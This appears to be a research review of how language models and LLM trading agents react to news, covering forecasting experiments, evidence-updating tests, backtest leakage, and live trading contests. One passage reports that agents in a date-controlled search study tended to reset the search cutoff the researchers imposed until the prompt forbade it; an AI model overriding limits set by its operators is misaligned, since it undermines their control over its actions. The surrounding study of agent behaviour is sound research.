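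The models did no better when they saw all the news since the question opened instead of only the latest item. Agreement with the crowd fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 34% to 30% for the 8-billion one, and hardly changed for the smallest. When asked only for the direction, the 7-billion model wrongly answered "up" in 278 cases where the crowd's forecast hadn't moved, compared with 221 when it saw a single item. This resembles Lu and Zhang's finding that more coverage produced higher forecasts. Showing the models the crowd's forecast didn't help either.

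### Beliefs that harden without news

He and colleagues found entrenchment, measured as a positive martingale slope, in 51 of 54 set-ups where a single model reasoned step by step. The set-ups covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4.

The effect was weakest in forecasting, where the slope averaged 0.037 per step of reasoning, compared with 0.086 when models judged whether a conference would accept a paper and 0.103 when they discussed contested opinions. At a slope of 0.037, two forecasts 60 points apart drift only about two points further apart in one step, but this can add up. If beliefs drift away from 50% and the slope stays the same, a forecast of 75% would reach about 86% after ten steps. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, no slope differed reliably from zero.

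The forecasting questions came with no news, however, so this result is compatible with overreaction to news. An agent might change its forecast too much in response to a headline, then push it further in the same direction as it reasons.

### Newer models and other kinds of evidence

The best evidence on more recent models comes from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other models on claims such as that a particular drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. For each claim, a model saw up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and after each result gave the probability that the claim was true. A direct experiment, which the model never saw, determined whether the claim was true, and half of the claims were.

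The researchers grouped the models' updates by size and checked how often the claims in each group turned out to be true. They summarized the comparison as a slope, which is 1 when updates are the right size on average and below 1 when they are too large. Every model scored below 1. Qwen3-30B answering without reasoning scored lowest, at 0.13. At that slope, evidence that moved the model from 50% to 90% should have moved it only to about 57%. A Qwen model that Igoe and colleagues had trained for the task scored 0.89, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between these two.

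This shows overreaction more convincingly than any of the news studies, because it compares the size of each update with real outcomes and doesn't depend on where the model's beliefs started. Random variation in a model's answers would also lower the slope, so part of the effect may be noise. The evidence given to the model was much tidier than news, with each result summarized in a standard format.

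The order effect Igoe and colleagues describe is primacy bias, and the models did not obviously favor the latest result. In the most biased of their trained models, the effect was equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.26, and reasoning before answering reduced it. A model can therefore overreact to each new item without having recency bias.

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), models changed a patient's predicted risk of needing ventilation more after signs that the patient was getting worse than after equally strong signs of improvement. When the evidence was weak, part of this difference arose because a low risk has more room to rise than to fall. With moderate and strong evidence, the difference remained after adjusting for this. When the evidence was strong, bad signs produced the larger proportional change in 67% of comparisons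 and good signs in 27%.

A doctor may have good reason to treat a patient sooner when the signs are bad, but should still state the risk accurately. The economic forecasts described earlier showed the same tilt toward bad news. A trading agent with this fault would sell a company's stock after a warning and be slow to buy it back when the company withdrew the warning.

### Facts, rumors and the form of the question

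If models respond too strongly to news on average, wording may be one reason, because so much news is a report of what somebody said. Jhang described a short scene to a model and asked how likely a statement about it was. The model then received one more sentence that made the statement more or less likely. This sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The study covered 15 set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

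When the sentence was stated as a fact, the models' forecasts moved 16 to 29 points in the right direction on average. In 13 of the 15 set-ups, they moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less when the same sentence was presented as hearsay. GPT-6.1 Sol's forecasts, for instance, moved 25 points after a fact and 20 after hearsay. They also moved in the wrong direction slightly more often after hearsay (12% of cases) than after a fact (9%).

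Nobody knows how large these updates should have been, and Jhang does not claim they were too large or too small. But a drop from 25 points to 20 would fit a reader who believes an anonymous speaker four times out of five and ignores the speaker the rest of the time. That may be reasonable for everyday scenes, but it would be very trusting for takeover rumors.

The publisher's name made even less difference in Lu and Zhang's test. They attributed the same invented articles to major news agencies, obscure websites, or the outlets that appeared most often in their collection. The forecasts moved by 21 points whichever source was named.

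For some models, the answer format mattered more than whether the news was fact or hearsay. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, OLMo-2-7B's average movement fell from 20 points to 6, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell by only 2.5. A researcher could make a small model like OLMo-2-7B seem to react strongly or weakly by changing the answer format, which is another reason for caution about the 1-to-10 scale in Yuan and colleagues' study.

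### Cues that carry no news

Models also change their decisions in response to cues that are hardly evidence. Cherep (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, gave leading models a decision task designed for people, in which gathering information has a cost. Default options, suggestions and highlighted information changed the models' choices far more than people's, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably fix this oversensitivity. Some configurations of recent reasoning models were no more sensitive than people, but they used a lot of computation.

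This matters for an agent whose screen ranks stocks or highlights a "top story". But the experiment measured choices, and a cue can change a model's choices without changing its beliefs, so this is not direct evidence of overreaction to news.

Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, measured both. Eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, repeatedly chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock paid out 75% of the time and a bad one 25% of the time, and the model had to work out from the results which kind it had. The stock has a higher average payoff than the bond only when it is more than 80% likely to be good.

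Before each choice, the models described what a picture brought to mind. The instructions stated that the picture had nothing to do with the investment. Even so, the models chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after a positive picture than after a negative one. Their estimates of whether the stock was good hardly changed and stayed close to the correct Bayesian answer. They would have earned more by acting on those estimates. The effect was weaker in the GPT-5 models.

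The separation between belief and choice depended partly on the order of the questions. In the main experiment, the model gave its estimate after choosing and seeing the result. When Zheng asked for the estimate immediately after the picture, the picture affected the estimate too. So irrelevant emotional content can affect a model's beliefs if the question follows closely enough. A gloomy but unrelated story might likewise affect an agent's assessment of a stock if the agent reads it just beforehand.

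Zheng also trained one copy of GPT-4o mini on invented upbeat financial stories and another on invented gloomy ones, then had both rate the same real headlines. The upbeat copy's average score was 0.20 and the gloomy copy's was −0.41, where positive scores mean good news. Their scores differed most on headlines that were vague, stale or barely relevant to the company, and less on those with precise numbers. Other influences on the model seem to have more effect when the news is weak.

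### Dates and search results

The date on an item can also affect how a model treats it. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) reports an experiment in which seven models ranked passages by relevance to a search query. The researchers added made-up publication dates to the passages without changing the text. All seven models moved passages with newer dates up the list. The average date in the top half of the results became 4 to 15 months more recent, depending on the model and the set of passages.

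An agent that uses a model to pick its news could therefore develop recency bias before it makes any forecast. Even if it correctly weighs every item it reads, its view may be lopsided because it never received the older items. Favoring new items is often sensible for a question about next week's prices, but for a question about how often such mergers fail, it may remove the articles that would supply the base rate.

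*Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (Xian, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with a web search limited to results up to a chosen year. The agents used the search to help fill in missing words in the abstracts of scientific papers. The cutoff year affected their performance, especially for weaker models. In one test on papers from 2015, the similarity between the agent's text and the real abstract ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 for GPT-3.5 depending on the cutoff, but only from 0.91 to 0.93 for GPT-4o.

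This shows that a search tool's date limit affects an agent's output, but it is weak evidence of overreaction. A later limit can give the agent more information, sometimes including coverage of the paper itself, so a change in its answer may be entirely justified. The researchers also noticed that their agents tended to reset the limit, and had to forbid this in the prompt. Anyone comparing forecasts with and without recent news needs to check that the limit held.

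### Weak items and strong ones

If models share the human tendency to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, that might reconcile some of these findings.

The first half of this explanation has reasonable support. Small models raised their forecasts merely because articles existed, one model changed its forecast after reading about a trucking show, and models respond to nudges that hardly affect people. The biology test also used mostly weak evidence. In its section on drugs, 88% of the results were inconclusive. Igoe and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and most of the other models gave too much weight in that section to whole-genome summaries, which bear only indirectly on the gene in question. All the models gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work the same way as the one in the claim.

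But the models did not react strongly to every result. Their average response to inconclusive results in the biology test was small. In the medical study, their updates were larger when the evidence was stronger, unlike those of the poker-playing model described earlier.

The second half, underreaction to strong items, has hardly any support from studies of real events. The updates in Yuan and colleagues' study may have been too small, but their comparison doesn't separate decisive news from minor news. The medical updates grew with the strength of the evidence, but this doesn't show whether the largest ones were large enough. The biology slope averages all updates and was below 1 for every model, so if the models underreacted to strong results, their overreaction to the rest outweighed it.

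Some of these findings could arise simply because reading about an event makes a model more inclined to say yes. Such a model would seem to overreact to encouraging news and underreact to denials, however strong the news or the denial is. A researcher could check this by also asking the opposite question. If a model reads an article about a merger and then raises both its probability that the merger will go through and its probability that the merger will fail, the model is responding to the fact that the merger was covered rather than to what the article reports.

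Researchers could test the explanation about weak and strong items directly by applying the biology method to news and reporting results separately for each kind of item. Suppose a model gives takeovers a 40% chance after anonymous rumors and a 75% chance after official announcements, but they happen 20% of the time after rumors and 95% of the time after announcements. With equal numbers of rumors and announcements, the average forecast and the share of takeovers that happen are both 57.5%. Comparing only these averages would hide the model's overreaction to rumors and underreaction to announcements.

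## Replays of past markets

Forecasting studies show what a model predicts from the news, but not how it would trade on it. In a replay, which finance calls a backtest, an agent trades through a past period and should see only the prices and headlines available at each date. Researchers can rerun the same period with one change, such as different headlines, which is impossible in a live market. But a replay can easily give the agent information it could not have had at the time, which can make even an extreme reaction to news look like good judgment.

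### Headlines that arrive too early

The US stock market closes at 4 p.m. New York time, and many companies publish their results shortly afterwards. A replay that matches news to prices by calendar date pairs a 4:05 p.m. headline with that day's 4 p.m. price. The agent can then buy at a price from before the news came out.

Wang measured the effect with a simple trading rule and headlines from 2026. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat expectations or raised its outlook, and bets against it after a miss or a cut. When headlines were matched by date and trades ran from one close to the next, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade. When headlines were matched by publication minute and trades started at the next open, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the close. Trades on those headlines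 earned an average of 103.0 basis points in the first version and lost 8.3 in the second.

The error is largest for the news that seems most worth trading on. When Wang matched by date, stocks appeared to fall a further 0.79% relative to the market by the close of the day after bad earnings news. When he matched by minute, the further fall was only 0.08%. The same agent, trading heavily on earnings headlines, would therefore look shrewd in a replay matched by date but reckless in one matched by minute.

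Few studies give enough detail to rule this error out. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 papers on trading with language models. Timing mattered for 14 of the papers, but none of those fully documented when each kind of information became available and when the orders executed. Seven of the 14 reported nothing about trading costs. They picked the papers by hand, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field. A replay with incomplete documentation may also still be correct.

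### Models that remember the period

Correct timestamps don't help if the model learned what happened next during its training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how particular stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any market data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

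This kind of memory can hide overreaction, because an agent that remembers a company's recovery may ignore a frightening headline about it. To reduce the problem, Wang also ran each period blind, replacing company names with codes and dates with day numbers, and rescaling every share price to start at 100. In 43 pairs of runs, the agents that saw real names earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, mainly because they held more stock.

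Memory mattered more in a companion study, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), in which agents could trade just before 598 earnings announcements. An agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash earned 32.6 basis points per announcement when it saw the company's name and the announcement came before its training data ended. Without the name it earned 1.4. On later announcements it lost 25.5 even with the name, so most of its apparent skill at anticipating news was probably recall.

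### What the agents bought

In the 91 runs of Wang's main benchmark, six models traded the same 56 large US stocks in up to three periods: the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 4.6. The largest are mid-size commercial models, so the results may not apply to the most capable ones.

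Wang checked for leaks by feeding the recorded answers back through copies of the market in which every price and headline after a chosen day was random. If the prompts up to that day stayed identical, nothing from the future had reached the agent. All 109 runs he checked this way passed, including some from the no-news tests described below.

None of the 91 runs showed clear skill. Wang measured skill as alpha, the return left after subtracting what the agent would have earned from its exposure to the whole market and to common styles, such as growth stocks. Alpha averaged −2.3% a year and was not statistically significant in any run. Luck strongly affected single results. Two runs that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average.

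The prompt gave each stock a news score from −1 to 1, which the program calculated from positive and negative words in the headlines, with extra weight on recent and confirmed stories. All five models that traded actively were more likely to buy stocks with high scores, even after Wang accounted for recent returns and the other figures in the prompt. A rise of one standard deviation in the score added between 0.3 and 4.4 percentage points to the chance of a purchase, which averaged 3.0% per stock at each decision. But the score had essentially no relationship to the stock's return relative to the market over the next five days (rank correlation 0.004).

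The agents were most likely to buy stocks with good news about earnings or the company's outlook. Among stocks they didn't own, they bought 7.9% of these, 3.3% of those with other good news, and 1.6% of the rest. Their preference made sense, since earnings news moves prices more than most news does, but they acted too late to benefit. Wang checked hourly prices for the ten stocks with the most earnings news in 2026 and found that an hour after a headline, any remaining gain was too small to measure. The agents traded at the next morning's open or later.

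Like the individual investors described earlier, the agents were often drawn to stocks in the news and to stocks with unusually heavy trading.

### Taking the headlines away

If the headlines helped the agents, removing them should lower returns. Wang reran GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash on all three periods, with three seeds each, and changed only the news. In one version, the agents saw no news. In another, the swapped-news version, each stock that had headlines got another company's headlines, rewritten to use the stock's own code name. The agents therefore read the usual amount and kind of news, but about the wrong company.

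| Change | Effect on total return | Effect on five-day return per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No news | −0.3 points (−3.4 to +2.7) | +0.09 points (−0.08 to +0.24) |
| Swapped news | −2.2 points (−5.3 to +1.1) | +0.15 points (−0.05 to +0.38) |

All four 95% intervals, shown in brackets, include zero. In the ordinary runs, the agents gave the news as the reason for 29% of their decisions, so they were not simply ignoring it. But accurate news about the right company did not measurably improve those decisions.

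In the same table, taking away the headlines had no clear effect on the agents' returns. If overreaction had cost them a lot, their returns should have risen. The intervals are wide, though, so a loss of two points per period from misusing the news could easily go undetected.

In a third version, the agents decided at the close but also saw the headlines that came out that evening. Their orders still filled at the next open. The fresher news did not help, and their worst five-day loss was 1.1 points larger on average. That loss also grew, by 0.8 points, when the agents had no headlines at all, so risk did not simply rise with the amount of news.

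Swapped news could also show how strongly headlines drive buying. If the agents more often bought the stocks that received good headlines, the headlines would have to be the cause, because chance alone decides which stocks receive them. Wang compared the returns, decisions and risk of these runs, but not what the agents bought or how much they traded.

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller version of the no-news test in *STOCKBENCH*, a benchmark in which agents trade 20 large US stocks once a day. The test covered March to June 2025. Without news, Kimi-K2's return fell from 1.9% to 1.4%, while GPT-OSS-120B's stayed at −1.2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that news plays an important role. But when they repeated the test with news included, Kimi-K2's returns had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so a drop of half a point could easily be chance.

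### Bad headlines and the crash of 2020

Wang's agents sold 31.4% of the stocks they held after a bad headline, compared with 20.3% of their other holdings. Anyone who saw only these two figures would conclude that bad news made the agents sell. But agents that never saw the headlines sold 31.2% of the stocks with bad news and 23.7% of the others. They could see the falling prices, and that was apparently enough. (The gap between the two kinds of stock was a little wider with headlines, because the agents then sold fewer of their other stocks.)

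Selling the stocks with bad news wouldn't have helped, because they beat a fund that tracks the S&P 500 by an average of 1.09% over the next 20 trading days.

In the economic and medical experiments described earlier, models reacted more strongly to bad news than to good. By contrast, good news made Wang's agents more likely to buy, but bad headlines didn't measurably make them sell.

The agents sold heavily in the crash of 2020. On average they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on February 19 and only 14% at its low on March 23. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they were back to only 42%. They seem to have extrapolated from a month of falling prices.

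Headlines were not the main cause, however. Agents that read headlines lost 16.6% between the peak and the low, and those without headlines lost 15.9%. Both groups had sold nearly all their stocks by the low. Every prompt also included a measure of market volatility and a label for the state of the market, ranging from "risk-on" to "risk-off", so the agents had other reasons to sell.

The rebound doesn't prove that selling was a mistake at the time. An agent can reasonably hold less stock when prices are swinging widely, even if it can't predict their direction. Rules in the prompt could also change these holdings substantially, so the share in stocks is a poor guide to an agent's forecast.

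### What it costs to follow each day's tone

Wang also had GPT-5.6 Luna rate the tone of each day's headlines, then ranked the stocks by those ratings. The ranking had a small but statistically significant rank correlation of 0.021 with the next day's return, though no agent traded on it.

The trouble is that 82% of the top-ranked stocks changed every day. A portfolio that always held the top group would sell 82% of its value each day and spend the money on other stocks. Wang calculated that a cost of 2.7 basis points per side, meaning on each purchase and each sale, would cancel out the difference in return between the top and bottom groups. For a portfolio fully invested in the top group, that cost adds up as follows:

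cost per day = 2 × 0.82 × 2.7 = 4.4 basis points

cost per year = 4.4 × 250 trading days = about 1,100 basis points, or 11%

The portfolio would break even at a trading cost of 2.7 basis points. Wang charged his agents at least 5, and at that rate the same portfolio would lose about 20% a year. But his agents made decisions only every fifth trading day, so even one that replaced 82% of its portfolio each time would pay about 4% a year in trading costs.

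This churn would happen even if GPT-5.6 Luna rated the tone of every story perfectly, because different companies are in the news each day and the ranking keeps nothing from the day before. This is similar to the takeover example, where the agent ignores its earlier beliefs, except that here the trading rule itself discards the earlier information.

### A bargain in almost every fall

In the companion study, Wang asked agents directly whether the market had overreacted. He collected 409 cases in which one of the 56 stocks fell at least 3% on a day with fresh bad news about the company. The main agent answered four questions in order: what the news was, whether it would change the company's earnings over the next few years, how large a fall the news alone would justify, and whether to buy the stock, bet against it or do nothing. Wang closed each position after 20 trading days.

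With company names visible, the agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash assessed 385 price falls, called 368 of them too large, and bought 96% of the stocks. The results were nearly the same when the names were hidden. GPT-5.6 Luna called 268 of the falls too large and bought 72% of the stocks, while Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most of the falls about right.

These verdicts were not much use. Buying after every fall would have beaten the average of the 56 stocks by 0.94% over 20 days, mostly because of 2020. Gemini's purchases beat the average by 1.10%, a similar result because Gemini bought almost the same stocks. Returns after the falls that the three models called too large were 0.31 to 3.18 points higher than after the other falls, depending on the model, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

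The Gemini agent nearly always thought that bad news deserved a smaller fall than the actual one. This does not necessarily mean that it underreacted, because the question makes that answer more likely. The question is about the fall that the news alone would justify, while the actual fall also includes the whole market's movement that day. If the market drops 4% and a company with mildly bad news drops 6%, the fall is larger than the news justifies, but the price may still be right.

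The models' trades also depended on how many questions they were asked. Gemini 3.5 Flash bought nearly all of the stocks when the decision was split across questions, but bet against 42% of them when it made the whole decision in a single answer. GPT-5.6 Luna bought only 21% of the stocks when it decided in a single answer. The headlines and prices were the same, so these models had no fixed reaction to bad news that a researcher could call too strong or too weak.

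### Turnover and market conditions in other replays

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests two older trading programs on US stocks from 2004 to 2024. Its framework, FINSABER, picks from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later disappeared. This avoids a weakness in Wang's benchmark, whose 56 stocks all belong to companies that are large today.

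FinMem gives the model a layered memory of past events, while FinAgent adds tools and chart reading. Both programs used GPT-4o mini, but FinMem's commission ratio, Li and colleagues' measure of turnover, was five to nine times as high as FinAgent's. The difference must therefore come from the program around the model, such as its memory or instructions, and not from how GPT-4o mini reacts to news in general.

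Li and colleagues blame overtrading for FinMem's poor results. That is plausible, but its alpha was only about −1% a year and not statistically distinguishable from zero. FinMem's results also varied a lot with the test dates. Its published return on Microsoft shares was 23% over about six months and −22% in a test that ran two months longer.

StockBench can't show whether its agents traded too much, because Chen and colleagues report no turnover and charge no trading costs. (*Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* lists StockBench among the few systems that model costs, but Chen and colleagues state that it doesn't.) Eight of their 13 models earned more than the 0.4% return from simply holding all 20 stocks, and the best beat it by 2.1 points. Trading costs could have erased that lead. In the OpenPM benchmark, the models that rebalanced daily traded between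 50% and 100% of their portfolio's value per day. At that rate, a charge of five basis points on the value traded would cost roughly 2 to 4 points over StockBench's 82 trading days.

The three replays also disagree about when agents do badly:

| Replay | Falling market | Rising market |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's benchmark | Lost less than the market in 2022 | Earned less than the market in 2026 |
| FINSABER | Did worse than holding the stocks | Did worse than holding the stocks |
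| StockBench | Did worse than holding the stocks | Did better than holding the stocks |

The FINSABER row compares Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk. In years when the S&P 500 fell by at least 20%, FinMem's ratio was −0.97 and FinAgent's was −0.38, compared with −0.28 for holding the stocks. In years when the index rose by at least 20%, FinMem's ratio was −0.19 and FinAgent's was 0.12, compared with 0.61 for holding the stocks.

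Wang's agents kept on average 56% of their money out of stocks in 2022, which is enough to explain his row, since any investor who does that loses less in a falling market and gains less in a rising one. The other two rows have no such simple explanation, and the studies differ in their models, stocks and dates. The table doesn't support the idea that agents reliably panic when prices fall or get carried away when prices rise.

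### What a purchase reveals about a belief

Buying on good news is the closest these replays come to showing overreaction. Wang's agents might have overreacted by favoring stocks with good headlines. By the time they could trade, the price already reflected the headline, so they had almost no reason to change their positions.

But the preference was weak. Wang checked whether the agents' returns rose and fell with those of a portfolio that bought the stocks with the best news and bet against those with the worst. He found a significant positive link in only 10 of the 91 runs.

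The purchases also don't show how strongly the agents believed the news. An agent with no real opinion might use the headlines to choose between equally good stocks, which does no harm. Its order would look the same as one from an agent convinced that the stock will rise 5%.

Wang's agents made one decision a week and had no memory between decisions apart from the portfolio, so the record doesn't show brief swings in belief. If an agent would have panicked on Tuesday and calmed down by Wednesday, a replay that consults it on Friday won't show the panic.

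The companion study did record some beliefs. After reading about each fall, the agents gave the probability that the stock would drop at least another 10% within 20 trading days. Such a drop followed in 31% of cases. Wang reports that in blind runs, the best agent gave the higher probability to the stock that went on to have such a drop in 58% of comparisons, while ranking stocks by the size of the first fall was right in 56%.

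But an agent can rank stocks correctly and still overreact. For example, it might give one group a 60% chance of falling and another a 90% chance when the true chances are 20% and 40%. The agents also gave their probabilities only after reading the news, so nobody knows how much the news changed them. Wang could find out by asking for the same probabilities with the headlines hidden, then comparing both sets of answers with how often the stocks fell.

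## Live trading and simulated markets

Live tests avoid the leaks that spoil many replays, but researchers can't rerun a live day without the headlines, the way Wang reran past markets. Most live tests have also been short, and few record what the agents believed.

### Alpha Arena's first season had no news

The best-known live test is Alpha Arena, a contest organized by the startup Nof1. In its first season, over about 17 days in October and November 2025, six models each traded $10,000 of real money in six cryptocurrencies. They used perpetual futures, contracts for betting on a rise or fall in price, often with borrowed money. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, a program sent each model recent prices, trading volumes and the state of its account every two to three minutes. The program sent no news, so none of the trades were reactions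 to headlines.

Four of the six models lost money. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* reports that Gemini made 238 trades and lost $5,671, while Claude made only 38 and lost $3,081. GPT-5 lost the most, $6,267. Qwen earned the most, $2,232, despite paying the most in fees, $1,654.

Benzinga also quotes Nof1's remark that trading costs dominated profits "in early runs", which were development runs before the season started. Nof1 found that its agents were taking tiny gains that fees wiped out, so it told them to make fewer, larger trades and to set exit conditions in advance. Fees mattered less during the season. Qwen paid the most in fees, $1,654, so fees can account for at most 29% of Gemini's loss.

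Some agents were patient. Claude once held a bitcoin position through 443 consecutive checks over almost 16 hours, until the price reached its target. In trial runs, Gemini more often abandoned its exit plan and closed early. Nof1 also found a more basic cause of bad trades. Early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest, but several models read them as oldest to newest despite explicit notes. This would make a falling price look like a rising one, and an auditor might mistake the resulting trades for a strange reaction to the market.

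Luck could explain the rankings. *Zero alpha* (2025) simulated random trading in the same cryptocurrencies, with similar leverage (borrowing to enlarge a bet) and a similar number of trades. Midway through the season, when two models had more than doubled their money, a random trader would have matched the leader about 10% of the time. By the end, no model had clearly done better than chance.

### Four contests on technology stocks

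Nof1 started four more contests in November 2025, in which eight models traded US technology stocks for two weeks. A 2026 Bloomberg article, republished by ThinkAdvisor, reports that six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of their money. In the contest where models could see how their rivals were doing, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt.

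News may not have contributed to this difference. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) mentions market news only in describing another contest, New Baseline, where the models also had a memory and could revise their approach. The other contests emphasized protecting capital, watching rivals and using high leverage. Comparing New Baseline with them wouldn't isolate the effect of news, because the goals and tools differed too.

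Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, thinks models buy and sell too often and poorly weigh things like analyst ratings and shifts in sentiment. That would fit overreaction, but the contests didn't test it. Azhang also has a commercial interest in the diagnosis, since Nof1's business is a system for building trading agents.

### Trading on daily headlines

*LiveTradeBench* gave its agents news. For 50 trading days from August to October 2025, 21 models each managed a portfolio of US stocks and another of bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where a contract pays $1 if its outcome occurs. The agents cited news in their explanations more often than prices or their existing positions. All 21 made money on stocks, but 17 lost money on Polymarket, one of them 58%.

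One bet was on whether Russia and Ukraine would agree to a ceasefire in 2025. On October 13, most agents switched from No to Yes after reading that the United States had shared intelligence to help Ukraine strike Russian energy targets, and that President Zelenskyy thought the Gaza deal brought hope for Ukraine. The price hardly moved and the agents made no profit, which the paper describes as overreaction. Four days later, Zelenskyy visited the White House and most agents added to their Yes positions. This time the price rose and they made money.

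The price over the next day or so is a poor measure of how informative either story was, though. As in the replays, a trade also doesn't show how much the agent's belief changed. The agent built on Grok-3 put the chance of a ceasefire at 15% on October 13. If a Yes contract costs 15 cents, an agent that raises its estimate from 14% to 16% has a reason to switch from No to Yes.

The paper also tested whether timely decisions helped, by replacing each day's positions with those the agent had chosen some days earlier. On Polymarket, acting late lowered returns by about two percentage points. In the stock market, a two-day delay changed returns by only 0.03 points, in the agents' favor. So even with free trading, fresh stock decisions added very little over those two days. But this test can't show whether the agents traded too often, because the delayed portfolio makes the same trades a few days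 later.

*LiveTradeBench* suggests that overreactive changes caused GPT-4.1's 34% loss on Polymarket. The paper measures returns and risk but not turnover, so this explanation is a guess.

In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran a trading contest called Agent Market Arena. Four trading programs, each run with five different models, made one decision a day about Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether during August and September 2025. GPT-5 nano first merged overlapping stories into a daily summary so that repeated news wouldn't count twice. This removes one likely cause of overreaction but makes the results less relevant to agents that read a raw news feed.

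The choice of program affected returns more than the choice of model did. For each asset, one program, HedgeFundAgent, earned exactly the same return with all five models, so its trades are very unlikely to have depended on how a particular model processed the news.

Qian and colleagues also describe how TradeAgent, another of the programs, responded to bitcoin news at three turning points. Twice it sold on good news instead of chasing it, and made a profit. The third time, after investors had withdrawn money from bitcoin funds, it bet that the price would fall and lost money when the price jumped. These are selected episodes and may not be typical of how the agent trades.

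The arena's results are a poor guide to churn because its return formula leaves out trading costs. The formula also treats "hold" as owning nothing, while the agents' instructions define it as keeping the current position, so holding periods calculated from the returns would be unreliable.

### Prediction markets with real money

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events. From January 12 to March 9, 2026, the agents could search the web and trade every 15 to 45 minutes. All of them lost money:

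| Model | Trades | Return |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 424 | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% |

The table is weak evidence that trading more leads to larger losses, since the rank correlation between trades and losses is only 0.09. Excluding Grok 4.1 Fast (bottom row), which traded the least and lost the most, raises the correlation to 0.9. Grok's problem was bad forecasts, since only 15% of the bets it held to the end were profitable.

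The agents closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before the outcome was known, and most models lost money on these early exits on average. Reversing a bet is expensive on such markets because an agent that buys a contract at 50 cents and can sell it for only 48 loses 4%, even if its estimate hasn't changed. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) likewise found in replays of Kalshi markets that naive trading could lose money to transaction costs.

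Still, an early exit isn't necessarily churn. Agents have good reason to close a position when new evidence weakens the case for it, and such positions tend to lose money even when closing them is sensible. The prompt also suggested trading on price movements and exiting before the outcome as one of two ways to profit. Most of the bets the agents held to the end were about the weather, where a new forecast can be strong evidence.

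The same models did much better on Polymarket, where they could choose their own markets. They lost an average of 1.1% there between February 9 and March 9. Gemini 3 Pro made 155 trades in that month and lost only 1.8%, so frequent trading didn't always mean heavy losses.

### Agents trading for their users

Barton and colleagues provide a larger record from two fleets of agents. In the first, agents traded crypto tokens with their users' money, and the median account ended with 49% of its starting value. The second fleet traded perpetual futures from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices.

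Agents in the second fleet chased rising prices. They opened positions in assets that had risen more than 0.75% in the past hour about two and a half times as often as they would have by choosing at random. The assets they picked had risen 1.37% on average over the previous four hours, but over the next four they fell 0.07%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. This looks like extrapolation, but some of the chasing may have come from the list of top gainers described earlier, which steered the agents' choices.

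The agents held positions for about as long as human retail traders on the same exchange (a median of 2.1 hours against 2.2), so faster trading doesn't explain why only 15% of the agents were ahead over a week, compared with 53% of the humans. Fees explain only about a third of the losses. The fleet lost $217,000 with fees at a standard rate and would have lost $148,000 without them.

Positions held for at least a day had a median return of 0.23%, while those held for less than an hour had a median loss of 0.15%. If agents close losing positions quickly, brief positions will have worse returns even when closing them was the right decision, so this difference doesn't show that the agents should have held on longer.

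Some reversals may happen without any news. Barton and colleagues gave models the same recorded market situations three times, without the option of doing nothing. Two Qwen3.7 models changed their choice of asset or direction in 90% to 95% of situations, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 35%. The changes did not measurably affect the quality of the choices in this test, but each change of position would cost money in a live account.

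Luck affected single runs here, as it did in the replays. In one comparison of identical agents run 15 minutes apart, one lost $88 and the other gained $21.

### When agents move together

On March 1, 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents in the first fleet bought the same token, FEET, within an hour. At the peak, they made 441 purchases in one minute. All of them ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B, and saw similar information about the same 12 tokens. Their portfolios also became more alike over the 21 days. Of the tokens held by at least one agent in a pair, the average share held by both rose from 30% to 47%.

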